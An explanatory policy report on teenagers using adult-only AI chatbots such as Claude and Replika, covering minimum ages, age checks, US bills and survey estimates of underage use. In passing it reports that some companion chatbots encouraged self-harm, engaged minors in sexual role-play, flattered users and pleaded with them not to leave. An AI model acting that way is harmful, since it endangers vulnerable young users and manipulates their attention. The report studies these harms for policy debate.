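# Teenagers on adult-only AI chatbots: underage use, age checks and the missing safety evidence

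## What counts as off-label use of a chatbot by a teenager

Off-label use of a chatbot is use by someone whom its terms of service exclude, here a minor. For example, a 16-year-old might get into Replika, an adults-only app that simulates a friend or partner, by entering a date of birth that makes her 19. According to the Welsh Government's guidance on the app, users enter their own date of birth and can easily enter a false one. This description may be out of date, because Replika's help page states that minors may not use the app and that some users must confirm their age before they can go on chatting.

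Replika is a companion chatbot, a program made to simulate a friend, partner or character over many conversations. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are general assistants for many tasks, though some people also use them for companionship. Both kinds run on large language models, which learn from text to produce fluent replies. An adult-only system is a chatbot or companion app whose terms require users to be 18 or older.

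### A word borrowed from medicine

In the United States, a company may market a medicine only for the uses that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved, which appear on the label. Lopez-Martinez (2024), in *Guardrails for avoiding harmful medical product recommendations and off-label promotion*, defines off-label use as use for a condition outside that labelling. The term also covers use in a group of patients, such as children, for whom the product has no approval. Doctors may lawfully prescribe off-label, and up to a fifth of prescriptions are off-label, but US law treats it as fraud when companies advertise such uses. So much prescribing stays off-label mostly because adding a use to the label takes time and money, and the extra sales may not repay the cost.

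When a child takes a medicine that researchers tested only on adults, nobody can tell from the adult trials alone whether the results apply to children. The same is true of a chatbot whose makers tested it on the assumption that the user is an adult. The evidence gap is the difference between what is known about a system's safety for its permitted users and what is known about its safety for the minors who also use it.

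The rest of the comparison is weaker. A medicine's label rests on trials that a regulator has reviewed, whereas a chatbot company writes the age limit into its own contract, and "18+" does not mean that anyone has shown the product to be safe at 18. There is also no prescriber. A doctor who gives an adult medicine to a child knows the child's age, weighs the risk and can follow up. The 16-year-old on Replika decides alone. She is an unrecognised teenager, meaning a minor whom the system treats as an adult because no age check caught her. If the app harms her, the company may well record it as harm to an adult.

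The two cases also differ legally, because the doctor's off-label prescription is ordinary practice, while the girl who gave a false birth date is breaking the terms she has just accepted.

### Four situations that reports often mix

News stories and surveys about "kids on chatbots" tend to run together several quite different situations:

- A minor uses an adult-only system, like the 16-year-old on Replika.
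- A teenager aged 13 to 17 uses the adult mode of a service that also has a teen version, meaning a separate mode or product with extra protections for that age group.
- A teenager uses a service without the parental consent that its terms require.
- A child under 13 uses a service with a minimum age of 13.

This report focuses on minors using adult-only systems and teenagers using adult mode, because in both cases the chatbot answers a minor as it would answer an adult. Calling the second case "off-label" stretches the word a little, since the terms allow the teenager on the service, but she is not using the version meant for her age group.

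Missing parental consent is a different problem. A 15-year-old who gave her true birth date but never asked her mother may have every protection the company offers to teenagers, but no parent who knows she is using the chatbot. Children under 13 are a separate case because they are at a different stage of development and a separate body of privacy law applies to them. The situations can also overlap. For example, a 15-year-old may claim to be 20 and use the chatbot in adult mode without parental consent.

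The headline figure from a survey published in 2025 by Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, does not separate permitted from off-label use. Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* reported that the survey's definition of "AI companions" included Character.AI, Nomi and Replika, as well as ChatGPT and Claude when teenagers used them as companions. ChatGPT was open to 13-year-olds at the time and Claude was not, so a 14-year-old who reported using an AI companion could have been a permitted user of one product or an excluded user of another.

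### The minimum ages

Evidence on how common adult-only terms are comes from *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed the public policies of 25 of the most visited chatbots, 15 of them companions and 10 general assistants. The study excluded pornographic services and chatbots built specifically for mental health. It also tested how the chatbots responded to simulated teenagers in crisis.

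Of the 25 chatbots, 13 have a minimum age of 18 (nine companions and four general assistants) and ten have a minimum age of 13 (four companions and six general assistants). The other two, both companions, have minimum ages of 14 and 17.

Only nine of the 25 chatbots had any standard procedure for checking age, and Brewster and colleagues counted typing in a date of birth as one. Even if all nine were adult-only, at least four other adult-only chatbots had no procedure. Eleven of the 25 did not require users to sign in.

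These figures are a snapshot from 2025 and count products rather than users. The median general assistant in the sample drew about 152 million visits a month and the median companion 1.8 million, so a small companion app counts as much as a service with a hundred times its traffic. The sample also left out pornographic chatbots, which probably lowered the adult-only share.

The terms of the best-known services have changed since then. Of the seven covered here, only Claude and Replika bar 16-year-olds entirely. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) set the minimum age for Claude at 18, or higher where local law requires it. Anthropic no longer relies only on the user's word. New laws in some US states require app stores to verify ages and pass the information to app developers. Anthropic uses this information to block people listed as under 18 from the Claude mobile app, according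 to its help page *Minimum age requirement access restriction*. SQ Magazine reported that a privacy policy revised in 2026 also lets Anthropic request age verification from existing users who show signs of being under 18.

ChatGPT is open to users from age 13, or from the national minimum age where there is one, and OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) require anyone under 18 to have a parent's or guardian's permission. Under the *Europe Terms of Use*, teenagers should also ask their parent to read the terms with them.

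Grok has a similar rule with a stronger warning. Under SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), dated 27 October, users must be at least 13, and those aged 13 to 17 need a parent to permit the use and agree to the terms. In the same section, SpaceXSI warns that, with certain features or suggestive prompts, the replies may involve "coarse language, crude humor, sexual situations, or violence". These terms do not cover Grok inside the social network X, which has its own terms. Common Sense Media found in its review of Grok that sign-up required only a self-reported birth date and that nobody enforced the parental permission requirement.

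Google's *What you need to sign in to Gemini Apps* sets a minimum age of 13, or the applicable national age, for personal and school accounts and 18 for work accounts. Younger children can now use Gemini too if a parent switches it on, except in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, according to Google's guide for parents. The guide also describes added content filters for minors, including filters meant to stop Gemini from claiming to be a person or to have human emotions. These filters apply to minors who have signed in. Some features of the Gemini web app work without signing in, and a teenager whose account has an adult's birth date would presumably not get the filters either. She would then be using Gemini in adult mode, even though the service allows teenagers.

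Meta AI, the assistant inside Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook, has a minimum age of 13, according to *Meta AI* by Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner. An update to Meta's *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (2025) announced a temporary worldwide pause on teenagers' access to the company's AI characters. Teenagers could still use the assistant, with "age-appropriate protections". The pause covered users who had given a teenager's birthday and those who claimed to be adults but whom Meta's age prediction software flagged as likely teenagers.

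Character.AI, where users create characters and chat with them, is the hardest service to classify. ConductAtlas (2026), an automated tracker of companies' legal documents, recorded a minimum age of 13 in the terms of May 2026, or 16 in the European Economic Area and the United Kingdom. But open-ended chat with characters, the site's main activity, has been for adults only since late 2025. The company announced that October that it would end this chat for under-18s by 25 November and was introducing a new system to establish users' ages (Fortune, 2025). Australia's eSafety Commissioner says teenagers now have a dedicated version with restricted chat and a two-hour daily limit. A 16-year-old may therefore hold an account but may not use open-ended chat. If she does so because she is treated as an adult, she is using the adult mode of a service with a teen version, although in practice her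 position is close to that of the girl on Replika.

### Why 13, and why 18

Companies rarely explain why they chose one minimum age over the other, so any explanation has to rely on the law and the contracts.

The minimum age of 13 comes from American privacy law. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires the online services it covers to obtain verifiable parental consent before they collect personal information from a child under 13. Most companies would rather not run that process, so they set a minimum age of 13. As an example of the burden, OpenAI's *Under 18 API Guidance* bars developers who build products on OpenAI's models from processing the personal data of under-13s through those models unless they have first arranged for OpenAI to retain none of it. Other countries set different age limits, so Google's minimum age for an account is 14 in Spain and Chile and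 16 in Slovenia.

The minimum age of 18 has more to do with contracts and liability. In most US states, a person under 18 can cancel a contract, which weakens the clauses in chatbot terms that protect the company. Anthropic, for example, caps its total liability to a user at $100 or six months' fees, whichever is greater, and OpenAI sends most disputes to arbitration. A company that wants teenage customers can instead require a parent to accept the terms and take responsibility for all use of the service, as SpaceXSI does. An 18+ rule also lets a company argue, convincingly or not, that a minor who came to harm was not supposed to be using the service. And it leaves a companion app freer to offer romantic or sexual role-play.

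None of these reasons shows what a 16-year-old can safely use. An adult-only rule may reflect a judgement that the product would be bad for teenagers, or just legal caution, and the age limit alone does not show which.

### Age assurance and actual knowledge

Age assurance is any method of establishing a user's age. Self-declaration relies on what the user says, usually by typing a birth date or ticking a box. Estimation or prediction infers an age from evidence such as a photo of the user's face or how they use the account. Verification checks the user's age against a document such as a passport or driving licence. Many reports call all of these "age verification", which obscures the difference between typing a birth date and showing a passport.

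Actual knowledge is a legal standard under which a company's duties begin only once it knows that a user is a minor. COPPA applies this standard to services not aimed at children. Google's account policy works similarly. Once Google learns that a user may be too young for an account, the user has 14 days to fix the problem before Google disables the account.

The sale of Character.AI shows that protecting a teenager's data can depend on whether the company knows the user is a minor. The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia asked the court to protect users' private data, including children's, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. On 2 December, the Character.AI team promised in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that no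 accounts or data of under-18 users would pass to the buyer. The court has yet to approve the sale. But Character.AI can hold back only the accounts it has identified as belonging to minors. If a 16-year-old signed up as a 19-year-old and no check has caught them since, their account and chat history would presumably go to the new owner along with the adults' accounts.

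## Three views on what to do about underage use

People who write about underage chatbot use rarely defend the present arrangement, in which a 16-year-old can get the adult product by typing a false birth date, but they disagree about the remedy. One group wants companies to check ages properly and keep minors out of companion chatbots. Another would let teenagers in but give them a version built for their age. A third objects to making every user prove their age, and would rely on parents, education and narrower duties for companies.

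American lawmakers have taken up all of these ideas, often in the same bill. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills introduced in the states this year.

### Keep minors out and enforce it

The most developed argument for exclusion is *From Bans to Recalls* (2026), a policy brief by the legal scholar Gaia Bernstein for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Bernstein argues that companion chatbots cause harm in several ways. They lack guardrails, so some have encouraged self-harm or engaged minors in sexual role-play. Their makers design them to hold users' attention, with flattery and even pleas not to leave. They may also stunt social development, because a companion that is always available and reassuring spares teenagers the quarrels and embarrassments that teach people to get along.

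She thinks most laws deal only with the guardrails. Making a chatbot display a crisis hotline doesn't help a 14-year-old who spends every evening with an agreeable chatbot instead of with friends, whereas barring minors from companion chatbots would address all the harms.

Bernstein argues that competition keeps any one company from making its companion safer alone. Companies compete for users' time, so one whose product does less to keep people talking loses users to its rivals. Only a rule that binds every company would change that. Makers of drugs and medical devices must already prove safety before they sell, but software makers need not, unless they intend the software for a medical purpose. Bernstein would have regulators look at a product's effect on health instead of its stated purpose. The maker of a new companion would then have to show before launch that its guardrails work, that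 it does not foster excessive use and that it does not displace human relationships.

Approval before launch would not cover the AI companions people already use, so Bernstein also proposes recalls. Most recalls are voluntary, but carmakers and device makers withdraw faulty products because they know a regulator could force them to. No agency has that power over chatbots. She would give it to the FDA, the Federal Trade Commission or a new body, and require companies to report harms. Software is also easier to recall than a car. Carmakers already fix some defects by remote update, and a chatbot company could switch off a harmful feature remotely too.

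Finally, Bernstein argues that legislators' proposed bans on companion chatbots for minors would work as recalls. They would take an unsafe product away from the people it endangers, leave customer-service bots and travel planners alone, and let the maker return with a safer design. Similarly, the FDA sends back more than a third of drug applications with a list of deficiencies, and most companies that resubmit eventually win approval.

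The argument about competition is persuasive, but the recall analogy is weaker. A recall normally follows a finding that a particular product has a defect and ends when the maker fixes the defect, whereas a ban on a whole category needs no finding about any product in it. The proof Bernstein wants would also be hard to produce. To show that a companion does not displace friendships, researchers would have to give it to some teenagers and follow them for months or years. She envisages testing "on a limited basis" before a product returns, but somebody would still have to decide how much evidence is enough.

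Bernstein responds to the objection that minors will evade age limits. She says the aim is to make exclusion the default, so that a company without proper checks faces the same consequences as for any other safety violation. If companies move abroad, she argues, Apple and Google could remove their apps from American app stores, and payment processors could refuse to serve them, as they do with illegal gambling sites. She concedes that neither measure is perfect.

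She rejects parental consent as a substitute because minors whose parents agree would still have access. Her earlier research found that children routinely get around parental controls and that companies have little reason to enforce them.

On free speech, she argues that laws against flattery or human imitation regulate how a product works rather than what it expresses, and that courts have so far declined to treat companions' output as protected speech. She cites only one case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, from a federal trial court in Florida, which is thin support for a national ban.

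### New York's law and the GUARD Act

New York has gone furthest. Governor Kathy Hochul signed Senate Bill 9051B on 28 October 2026, saying there had been "too many tragic incidents that should have been stopped" (Gioino, *'As New York’s mom Governor, I’m taking action'*, 2026). The state Assembly had passed it unanimously despite opposition from technology and business groups, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. State Attorney General Letitia James, who will enforce the law, helped write it, according to *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a fact sheet by Common Sense Media, which supports the law.

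The law does not shut minors out of anything. The bill's text, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), lists 12 "unsafe" features that companies may not provide to users under 18:

- Six concern the chatbot's manner. It may not suggest that it is human, alive or has feelings, claim a personal or professional relationship with the user or a position of authority, offer personal opinions or emotional appeals, flatter, raise the user's emotions unprompted, or deceive minors about being a machine.
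- One concerns memory. The chatbot may not use health information or personal matters that it learned more than 12 hours ago or in an earlier session.
- Four concern more direct dangers: promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug and alcohol abuse; sexually explicit material; encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoidance of help; and putting engagement ahead of the chatbot's own guardrails.
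- The last is a catch-all. The attorney general may add other features that simulate companionship or deceive minors.

Despite the word "companion", the law covers almost any chatbot that holds an open-ended conversation, so it applies to ChatGPT as well as Replika. It exempts customer-service bots, narrow technical tools and systems that businesses use internally.

The rule for users whose age has not been checked matters most for off-label use. A company may provide the barred features only if an approved method has shown that the user is not a minor. Everyone else, including an adult who declines the check, must get the restricted chatbot. A typed birth date counts only if it indicates that the user is a minor, so a 16-year-old cannot unlock the barred features by claiming to be 19. Companies must offer more than one way to establish age, and at least one must either require no government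 identification or keep the user anonymous to the company. They must delete the age data immediately after the check, unless another law requires them to keep it. A teenager whom an approved check mistakenly classifies as an adult is a harder case, because the bill defines a "covered minor" as someone the company actually knows to be under 18.

The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, damages, the surrender of profits, and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and of algorithms trained on it. The state will also run a public website for complaints. Courts could shut a chatbot down, according to Levy (2026) in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. In *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, LaCasse called this a short turnaround for the companies.

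Some of the law's wording could backfire. If a teenager mentioned suicidal thoughts on Monday, the memory rule, read literally, would stop the chatbot from using that to answer her more carefully on Wednesday. The ban on unprompted questions about feelings might also stop it from asking how she is. The attorney general can write regulations to carry out the law, and may need to settle these points quickly.

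In practice the law combines exclusion with the idea of a teen version. The maker of a general assistant can comply by giving minors a chatbot without the barred features. A romantic companion app would have little left to offer without them, so its maker would probably exclude minors. A company that removes the features can serve teenagers again, which makes this law closer to Bernstein's recall than an outright ban would be. But the company does not have to prove anything first, and the attorney general sues if it gets the redesign wrong.

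The federal GUARD Act is a true exclusion bill. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced it with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, in October 2025. The Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to Hawley's office (*Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). It went onto the Senate's calendar on 11 May and has apparently not had a floor vote since.

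The committee changed the bill substantially, which some press accounts missed. K-12 Dive reported after the vote that all chatbot users would have to verify their ages, but that was true only of the original bill. The version the committee reported, the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026), would require an account and an age check only for users of AI companions. Companies would have to freeze existing companion accounts until the holders proved they were adults, and recheck ages periodically. A birth date alone would not be enough proof. Companies could accept an identity document, or age information from a bank, an app store or a phone's operating system if it came from a verified document. Minors could not use companions, even with a parent's consent.

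Hawley's substitute text, the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026* (2026), would set civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation. It would also make it a crime for companies to knowingly or recklessly offer chatbots that engage minors in sexually explicit conduct or induce them to harm themselves or others. The criminal fines would be the same size. The act would take effect 180 days after enactment and leave equally strict or stricter state laws in place.

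The bill defines a companion as a chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship or "emotional interaction" with the user. The chatbot must also show persistent affection, engage with the user's emotional disclosures, or have a lasting persona and present itself as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity. Replika clearly meets this definition, and ChatGPT might too if it responds warmly to a 15-year-old's account of a break-up. A cautious company could therefore conclude that it had to check everyone's age after all.

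The GUARD Act also has no procedure for letting teenagers back onto a companion chatbot once there is evidence that it is safe. Its maker could regain teenage users only by changing the product until it was no longer a companion. Bernstein counts the Act among the bans that work as recalls, but it lacks the return procedure that is part of her argument.

### Admit teenagers to a version built for them

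In October 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an exclusion bill, Assembly Bill 1064. The bill would have barred companies from offering AI companions to minors unless the products were "not foreseeably capable" of harm, according to *Government Has a Choice*, by the Canadian law professor Michael Geist. Newsom warned that such a broad prohibition might amount to a total ban on minors' use of AI. He also argued that adolescents need to learn to use AI safely, which is difficult if the law keeps them away from it.

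The warning about a total ban had some merit. A language model generates a new reply each time, so no maker can honestly certify that its model will never produce a harmful one. A company that took the test seriously would have had to turn away everyone under 18.

In the same week Newsom signed Senate Bill 243, which regulates companion chatbots but does not ban minors from using them. Companies must tell users that they are talking to an AI, follow a protocol when users mention suicide or self-harm, restrict sexual content for users they know to be minors and remind those users to take breaks. People injured by a violation can sue. In September 2026 he signed another law requiring chatbot developers to assess the risks to children every year, publish the results and submit their products to independent audits, according to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots*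 (2026).

California's approach, like Bernstein's, therefore requires the maker to produce evidence of safety, but it lets the maker sell without anyone's prior approval.

In December 2025, OpenAI added Under-18 Principles to its published rules for model behaviour. Under these principles, the model should put a teenager's safety ahead of other goals, encourage offline relationships and trusted sources of help, treat teenagers as neither small children nor adults, and set clear expectations. In August 2026, the company announced ChatGPT for Teens. If its age-prediction system classifies an account as a minor's, OpenAI moves the account into a filtered "under-18 experience". An adult moved by mistake can leave it by taking a selfie for a face scan.

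Geist argues that age-appropriate versions suit chatbots because a chatbot writes each answer in response to a prompt, whereas a social network pushes other people's posts to its users. A chatbot's maker can therefore shape answers differently for a 10-year-old and a 16-year-old. Geist wants the law to require age-appropriate design and audits of it.

Another argument is that chatbots could help teenagers who need mental-health support. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology-policy think tank, cites the national shortage of mental-health professionals, which it says affects more than 122 million Americans, and the stigma and cost that keep people from treatment. On this view, a chatbot that is free and available at midnight could be a place where a teenager first mentions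 a problem and learns where to get help, even if it doesn't replace a therapist. Evidence is needed on whether chatbots do this reliably, and ITIF itself adds the condition that people use them "safely and effectively".

Supporters also fear that teenagers locked out of the big services will move to worse ones. Geist notes that the major companies at least have safety teams, procedures for users at risk of suicide and reputations to lose.

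People who favour exclusion reply that a company can loosen the restrictions on a teen version as easily as it tightened them. Bernstein cites OpenAI's changes to how ChatGPT responds to suicidal thoughts, which she attributes to competition for users rather than clinical evidence. An annual audit would catch such a change late.

Character.AI's experience does not clearly support either side. After a lawsuit over the death of a 14-year-old user, the company gave under-18s a separate, more restrictive model and added monitoring tools for parents. Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* calls a separate version for minors "prudent" and better than shutting them out. But Character.AI later ended open-ended chat for minors. That decision alone does not show whether the restricted model was still not safe enough or the company wanted fewer lawsuits.

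A teen version also needs some way to recognise teenagers. If it relies on their word, it protects only those who tell the truth.

### Parents and narrower duties instead of age checks for everyone

Opponents of age checks mainly object that a check designed to find minors also applies to every adult. ITIF notes that typed birth dates are easy to falsify, while identity checks are more accurate but make people reveal who they are, and some adults have no government identification. It objects less to estimating age from a face, which it considers more private than showing a document. Any restriction also has to define what it restricts. ITIF asks whether a conversation about sexual orientation is a "sexual conversation", and would leave many such judgements to parents.

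Its alternative is a "child flag". A parent setting up a phone or tablet would mark the device's account as a child's. Apps and websites with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block that content if they found it. The parent would enter the age once per device, chatbot companies would collect no extra personal data, and adults would not have to prove their age.

The flag is inexpensive and private, but it is optional. Every app would treat a teenager as an adult if her parents never set the flag or if she had an old phone of her own. The idea is also closer to the exclusion camp than the rhetoric suggests, since it is meant to block minors from restricted content, and the revised GUARD Act would accept age information from an operating system. The main difference is that the GUARD Act treats an unmarked user as a possible child, while ITIF treats her as an adult.

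ITIF would start with parents for everything else. It says companies should offer controls that let parents set time limits, filter content, adjust privacy and switch off the rewards some apps use to bring children back every day. It also says schools and companies should teach children how chatbots work. ITIF supports some specific legal duties, including crisis referrals for suicidal users and labels on paid content, and wants Congress to fund more research.

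This group disagrees about mandatory parental controls. The CHATBOT Act, which Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced in April 2026, would require family accounts for children under 13. ITIF likes the bill's emphasis on parents but objects to its time limits and to letting parents read logs of conversations, since some teenagers ask about things they cannot safely raise at home. That objection is fair, but it is in tension with a policy that relies so heavily on parents. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, opposes the bill outright in Mullin's *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (2026). Even so, the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved a package that included family accounts in August, as Birnbaum (2026) reported in *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*.

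Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, objects that the GUARD Act would let companies operate freely as long as they kept children out, instead of pressing them to make their products safer for everyone. A chatbot that encourages self-harm is also dangerous to a 19-year-old. Public Knowledge wants chatbot companies to be held responsible for harm to any user. It opposes age limits for chatbots in general but accepts them for sexual chatbots, where it thinks the Supreme Court's decision in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* allows them.

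The original GUARD Act required age checks for every chatbot but barred minors only from companion chatbots. Public Knowledge's criticism of that version is partly mistaken because the group read the bill as closing nearly all chatbots to minors. The committee has since dropped the age checks for chatbots other than companions.

Geist adds that nobody can clearly define "AI chatbots" when Google's search page, Microsoft's office software and Apple's operating systems all contain AI. He also points to Australia's ban on social media for under-16s. After three months, about 70 per cent of the under-16s who had been active still had access to at least one of the regulated platforms. That is a poor result, but those who kept access may still have used the platforms less, and the figure is for social media, not chatbots.

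Geist wants governments to require companies to disclose their safety policies, modernise privacy law and impose an enforceable "duty to act responsibly". ITIF, by contrast, considers broad duties of care so vague that companies would over-censor to avoid lawsuits, and it encourages industry standards. Geist thinks voluntary commitments have already proved insufficient.

Bernstein and ITIF both compare chatbots with older hazards but reach opposite conclusions. ITIF rejects the public-health comparison because every cigarette contains the same dangerous compounds, whereas chatbots differ from one another. It also defends agreeable chatbots by citing a study in *Science* which found that users prefer sycophantic models even when the advice is bad. Bernstein cites what appears to be the same study for its finding that sycophancy promotes dependence. People can prefer a product that is bad for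 them, so the preference is weak support for ITIF's case.

### The facts that would decide between them

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much privacy adults should give up to protect other people's children, but much of it depends on facts.

If few teenagers use adult-only systems, age checks for millions of adults look disproportionate, and the case for ITIF's lighter measures is stronger. If many do, the present rules have failed, but a legislature would still have to decide whether to enforce them or to build something for the teenagers already using these systems.

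Exclusion and teen versions both depend on age checks that work. Accurate checks that kept little data would help both and would weaken the privacy objection. If many teenagers get past the checks, there is a stronger case for child flags, parental controls and making the adult product itself safer.

It then matters how a chatbot treats the teenagers whom the checks miss. If the adult mode detects that a user is probably 15 and responds with care, missing a teenager is less worrying and strict exclusion is harder to justify. If it engages in sexual role-play with that user or encourages self-harm, that would support Bernstein's view.

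The choice among these views depends mostly on how much companion chatbots harm or help teenagers. If they cause serious harm and bring little benefit, that would justify keeping minors out. If some teenagers get support from them, or move to worse services when they lose access, a supervised teen version looks better. If the harms and benefits are both small, that would favour leaving the decision to families.

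Whether new laws are needed depends partly on whether companies are legally responsible for minors who use adult-only chatbots. If courts hold companies liable for harm to minors who broke the terms, companies already have a reason to check ages and build safer products, much as Public Knowledge would like. If an "18+" clause protects companies from liability, the argument for a statute is stronger.

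Finally, a ban might discourage companies from testing how their chatbots treat minors. If so, teenagers who get past the ban would be using a product that nobody has tested for their age group, which would be an argument for audited teen versions. Bernstein's proposal could avoid this problem because a company would have to test its product to win approval, but the GUARD Act has no such requirement.

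## How many teenagers use systems closed to them

Nobody appears to have published a count of the teenagers who use adult-only chatbots. The closest figure covers only Claude and comes from a general survey of teenagers' online habits. It implies that between 400,000 and 900,000 Americans aged 13 to 17 were using Claude in autumn 2025, though its terms barred all of them. There is no comparable figure for Replika, the other adult-only companion apps, or the adult mode of ChatGPT or Gemini.

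### What the surveys asked

The Claude figure comes from *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (Faverio and Sidoti, 2025), a Pew Research Center report on a survey of 1,458 US teenagers aged 13 to 17, conducted between 25 September and 9 October 2025. Pew asked those who had heard of chatbots, "Do you ever use an artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot", and gave ChatGPT, Copilot and Character.ai as examples. Those who answered yes then picked the ones they "ever use" from a list of six. Of all the teenagers surveyed, 64% used some chatbot. ChatGPT was used by 59%, Gemini by 23%, Meta AI by 20%, Copilot by 14%, Character.AI by 9% and Claude by 3%.

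The 64% figure is a poor guide to how many teenagers use chatbots closed to them, because ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI all allow 13-year-olds, as Character.AI did when Pew ran the survey. Claude is the clear exception, since its terms exclude every teenager Pew surveyed.

Other surveys are less useful for this purpose. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) covers 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17, whom the polling firm SSRS surveyed from 18 to 26 March 2026. It found that 67% had "ever used" AI chatbots "such as ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok, Claude, or Copilot". That list mixes products open to teenagers with one closed to them, Claude, and includes no companion apps. Asked separately which AI they use most often, 1% of children named Claude, but that figure leaves out those who use it as a second or third choice. The survey's clearest sign of underage use is that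 58% of 9- to 12-year-olds had used a chatbot, although most of the big services start at 13.

Thorn, an American nonprofit that works against child sexual abuse, reports in *2025 Youth Perspectives on Online Safety* (2026) that nearly half of the minors surveyed had accessed "a platform, website, or app" before they met its minimum age. This figure covers the whole internet, so it is easy to misquote as a measure of underage chatbot use. A 17-year-old who opened an Instagram account at 11 counts, even if she has never used a chatbot. The finding does show that American children commonly break age rules, so it would be surprising if they all obeyed those of chatbots.

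Surveys outside the United States also measure chatbot use in general. *Use and perceptions of Artificial Intelligence among adolescents in Bradford, England* found that about three-quarters of the students surveyed used generative AI at least occasionally, mostly for schoolwork. Bickham, Schwamm and colleagues (2026), in *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect*, surveyed nearly 3,000 teenagers in the United States, Brazil and France in November and December 2025. Daily use was 36% in the United States, 46% in Brazil and 20% in France. Only teenagers who had already used a chatbot could take part, so these are shares of users, not of all teenagers.

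In Pew's survey, 44% of teenagers who used chatbots did so at least daily, compared with 36% in the survey by Bickham and colleagues a few weeks later. The two teams worded the question differently, and Pew recruited from a random sample of households while Bickham's team used a commercial survey network. Even so, an eight-point gap on such a simple question suggests that a figure as small as 3% should be treated with caution.

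### An estimate for Claude

The Census Bureau estimates that there are between 21 and 22 million Americans aged 13 to 17. Three per cent of that is a little over 600,000.

Pew gives its margin of error as 3.3 percentage points, but the margin on its 3% figure for Claude is smaller. Pollsters normally publish the largest margin, which applies to a share of about 50%, as Common Sense Media explains for its own survey. The margin for a share *p* is proportional to √(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is 0.5 when *p* is 50% and about 0.17 when *p* is 3%. The margin on the Claude figure is therefore about 3.3 × 0.17 ÷ 0.5, or 1.1 points. The true share probably lies between 1.9% and 4.1%, or roughly 400,000 to 900,000 teenagers.

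This range allows only for the luck of the draw in sampling. About 45 teenagers in the survey said they used Claude, and the whole estimate rests on them. There are several reasons to think that it is too low:

- Some teenagers may not admit to breaking a rule. This effect is probably modest, since Pew's question did not mention minimum ages and many teenagers may not know that Claude has one.
- Pew reached the teenagers through their parents. Of 2,067 eligible parents, 449 did not agree to let Pew contact their child, and nobody knows whether those children use chatbots more or less than the rest. McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *How Teens Use and View AI*, a second report on the same survey, found that only about half of parents said their teenager used chatbots, against 64% of the teenagers themselves. A teenager who uses Claude without her parents' knowledge has a reason to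 keep quiet in a survey that her parents arranged.
- Other companies build products on Claude, and a teenager using one of them may not know which model is answering. Whether she is an excluded user then depends on that product's terms.

The figure could also be too high, because a few wrong answers can greatly inflate a small percentage. If one in a hundred teenagers who had never used Claude ticked it by mistake or as a joke, they would account for about a third of the 3%. "Ever use" also counts teenagers who tried Claude twice for a history essay along with those who talk to it every night.

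The estimate is also more than a year old. Anthropic has since tightened its age checks, which should have reduced the number, but Claude has probably become better known among teenagers, as it has among adults. The 1% in the Common Sense Media survey of March 2026 does not show whether the number rose or fell, because it comes from a different question put to a wider age group.

The evidence supports only a rough estimate of several hundred thousand American teenagers. That number is fairly awkward for a legislature because it is only a few per cent of the country's teenagers, but far too many people to treat as a handful of rule-breakers whose safety a company need not consider.

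### Use measured on devices

Surveys depend on memory and candour, and research on social media has repeatedly found that most people cannot report their own use accurately. Software that records use on a child's phone avoids that problem. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications Use Among US Youth* (Maheux, Akre-Bhide and colleagues, 2026) used data from Aura, a monitoring app that parents pay for and install on their children's phones and tablets. A third of the 6,488 children aged 4 to 17 in the study used generative AI apps, as did half of those aged 15 to 17.

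Pew's figure for 15- to 17-year-olds was 68%, but this does not really conflict with the device study's result. The device study counted only apps whose main purpose is generative AI, which excluded Meta AI inside Instagram. It also could not record children's AI use on other devices, and in the Common Sense Media survey 44% of the children who used AI did so on a school computer or tablet.

Unlike the surveys, the device data measure how much the children use these apps. The median user spent 0.18 minutes a day on them, or about 11 seconds. The mean was 2.37 minutes, and the heaviest users spent more than 40 minutes a day. Most of the children counted as users therefore barely use the apps, while a small group use them a lot. If Claude and Replika follow the same pattern, far fewer teenagers use them heavily than use them at all. Nobody has measured either product separately in this way.

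The most direct evidence of underage use comes from monitoring children, so it does not depend on teenagers admitting to it. *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* (2026), a second paper from largely the same team, reports that the apps popular with the monitored children included Claude and Replika, which both bar minors. The popular apps also included CHAI and SpicyChat AI, which belong to a group marketed for companionship and for romantic or sexual role-play.

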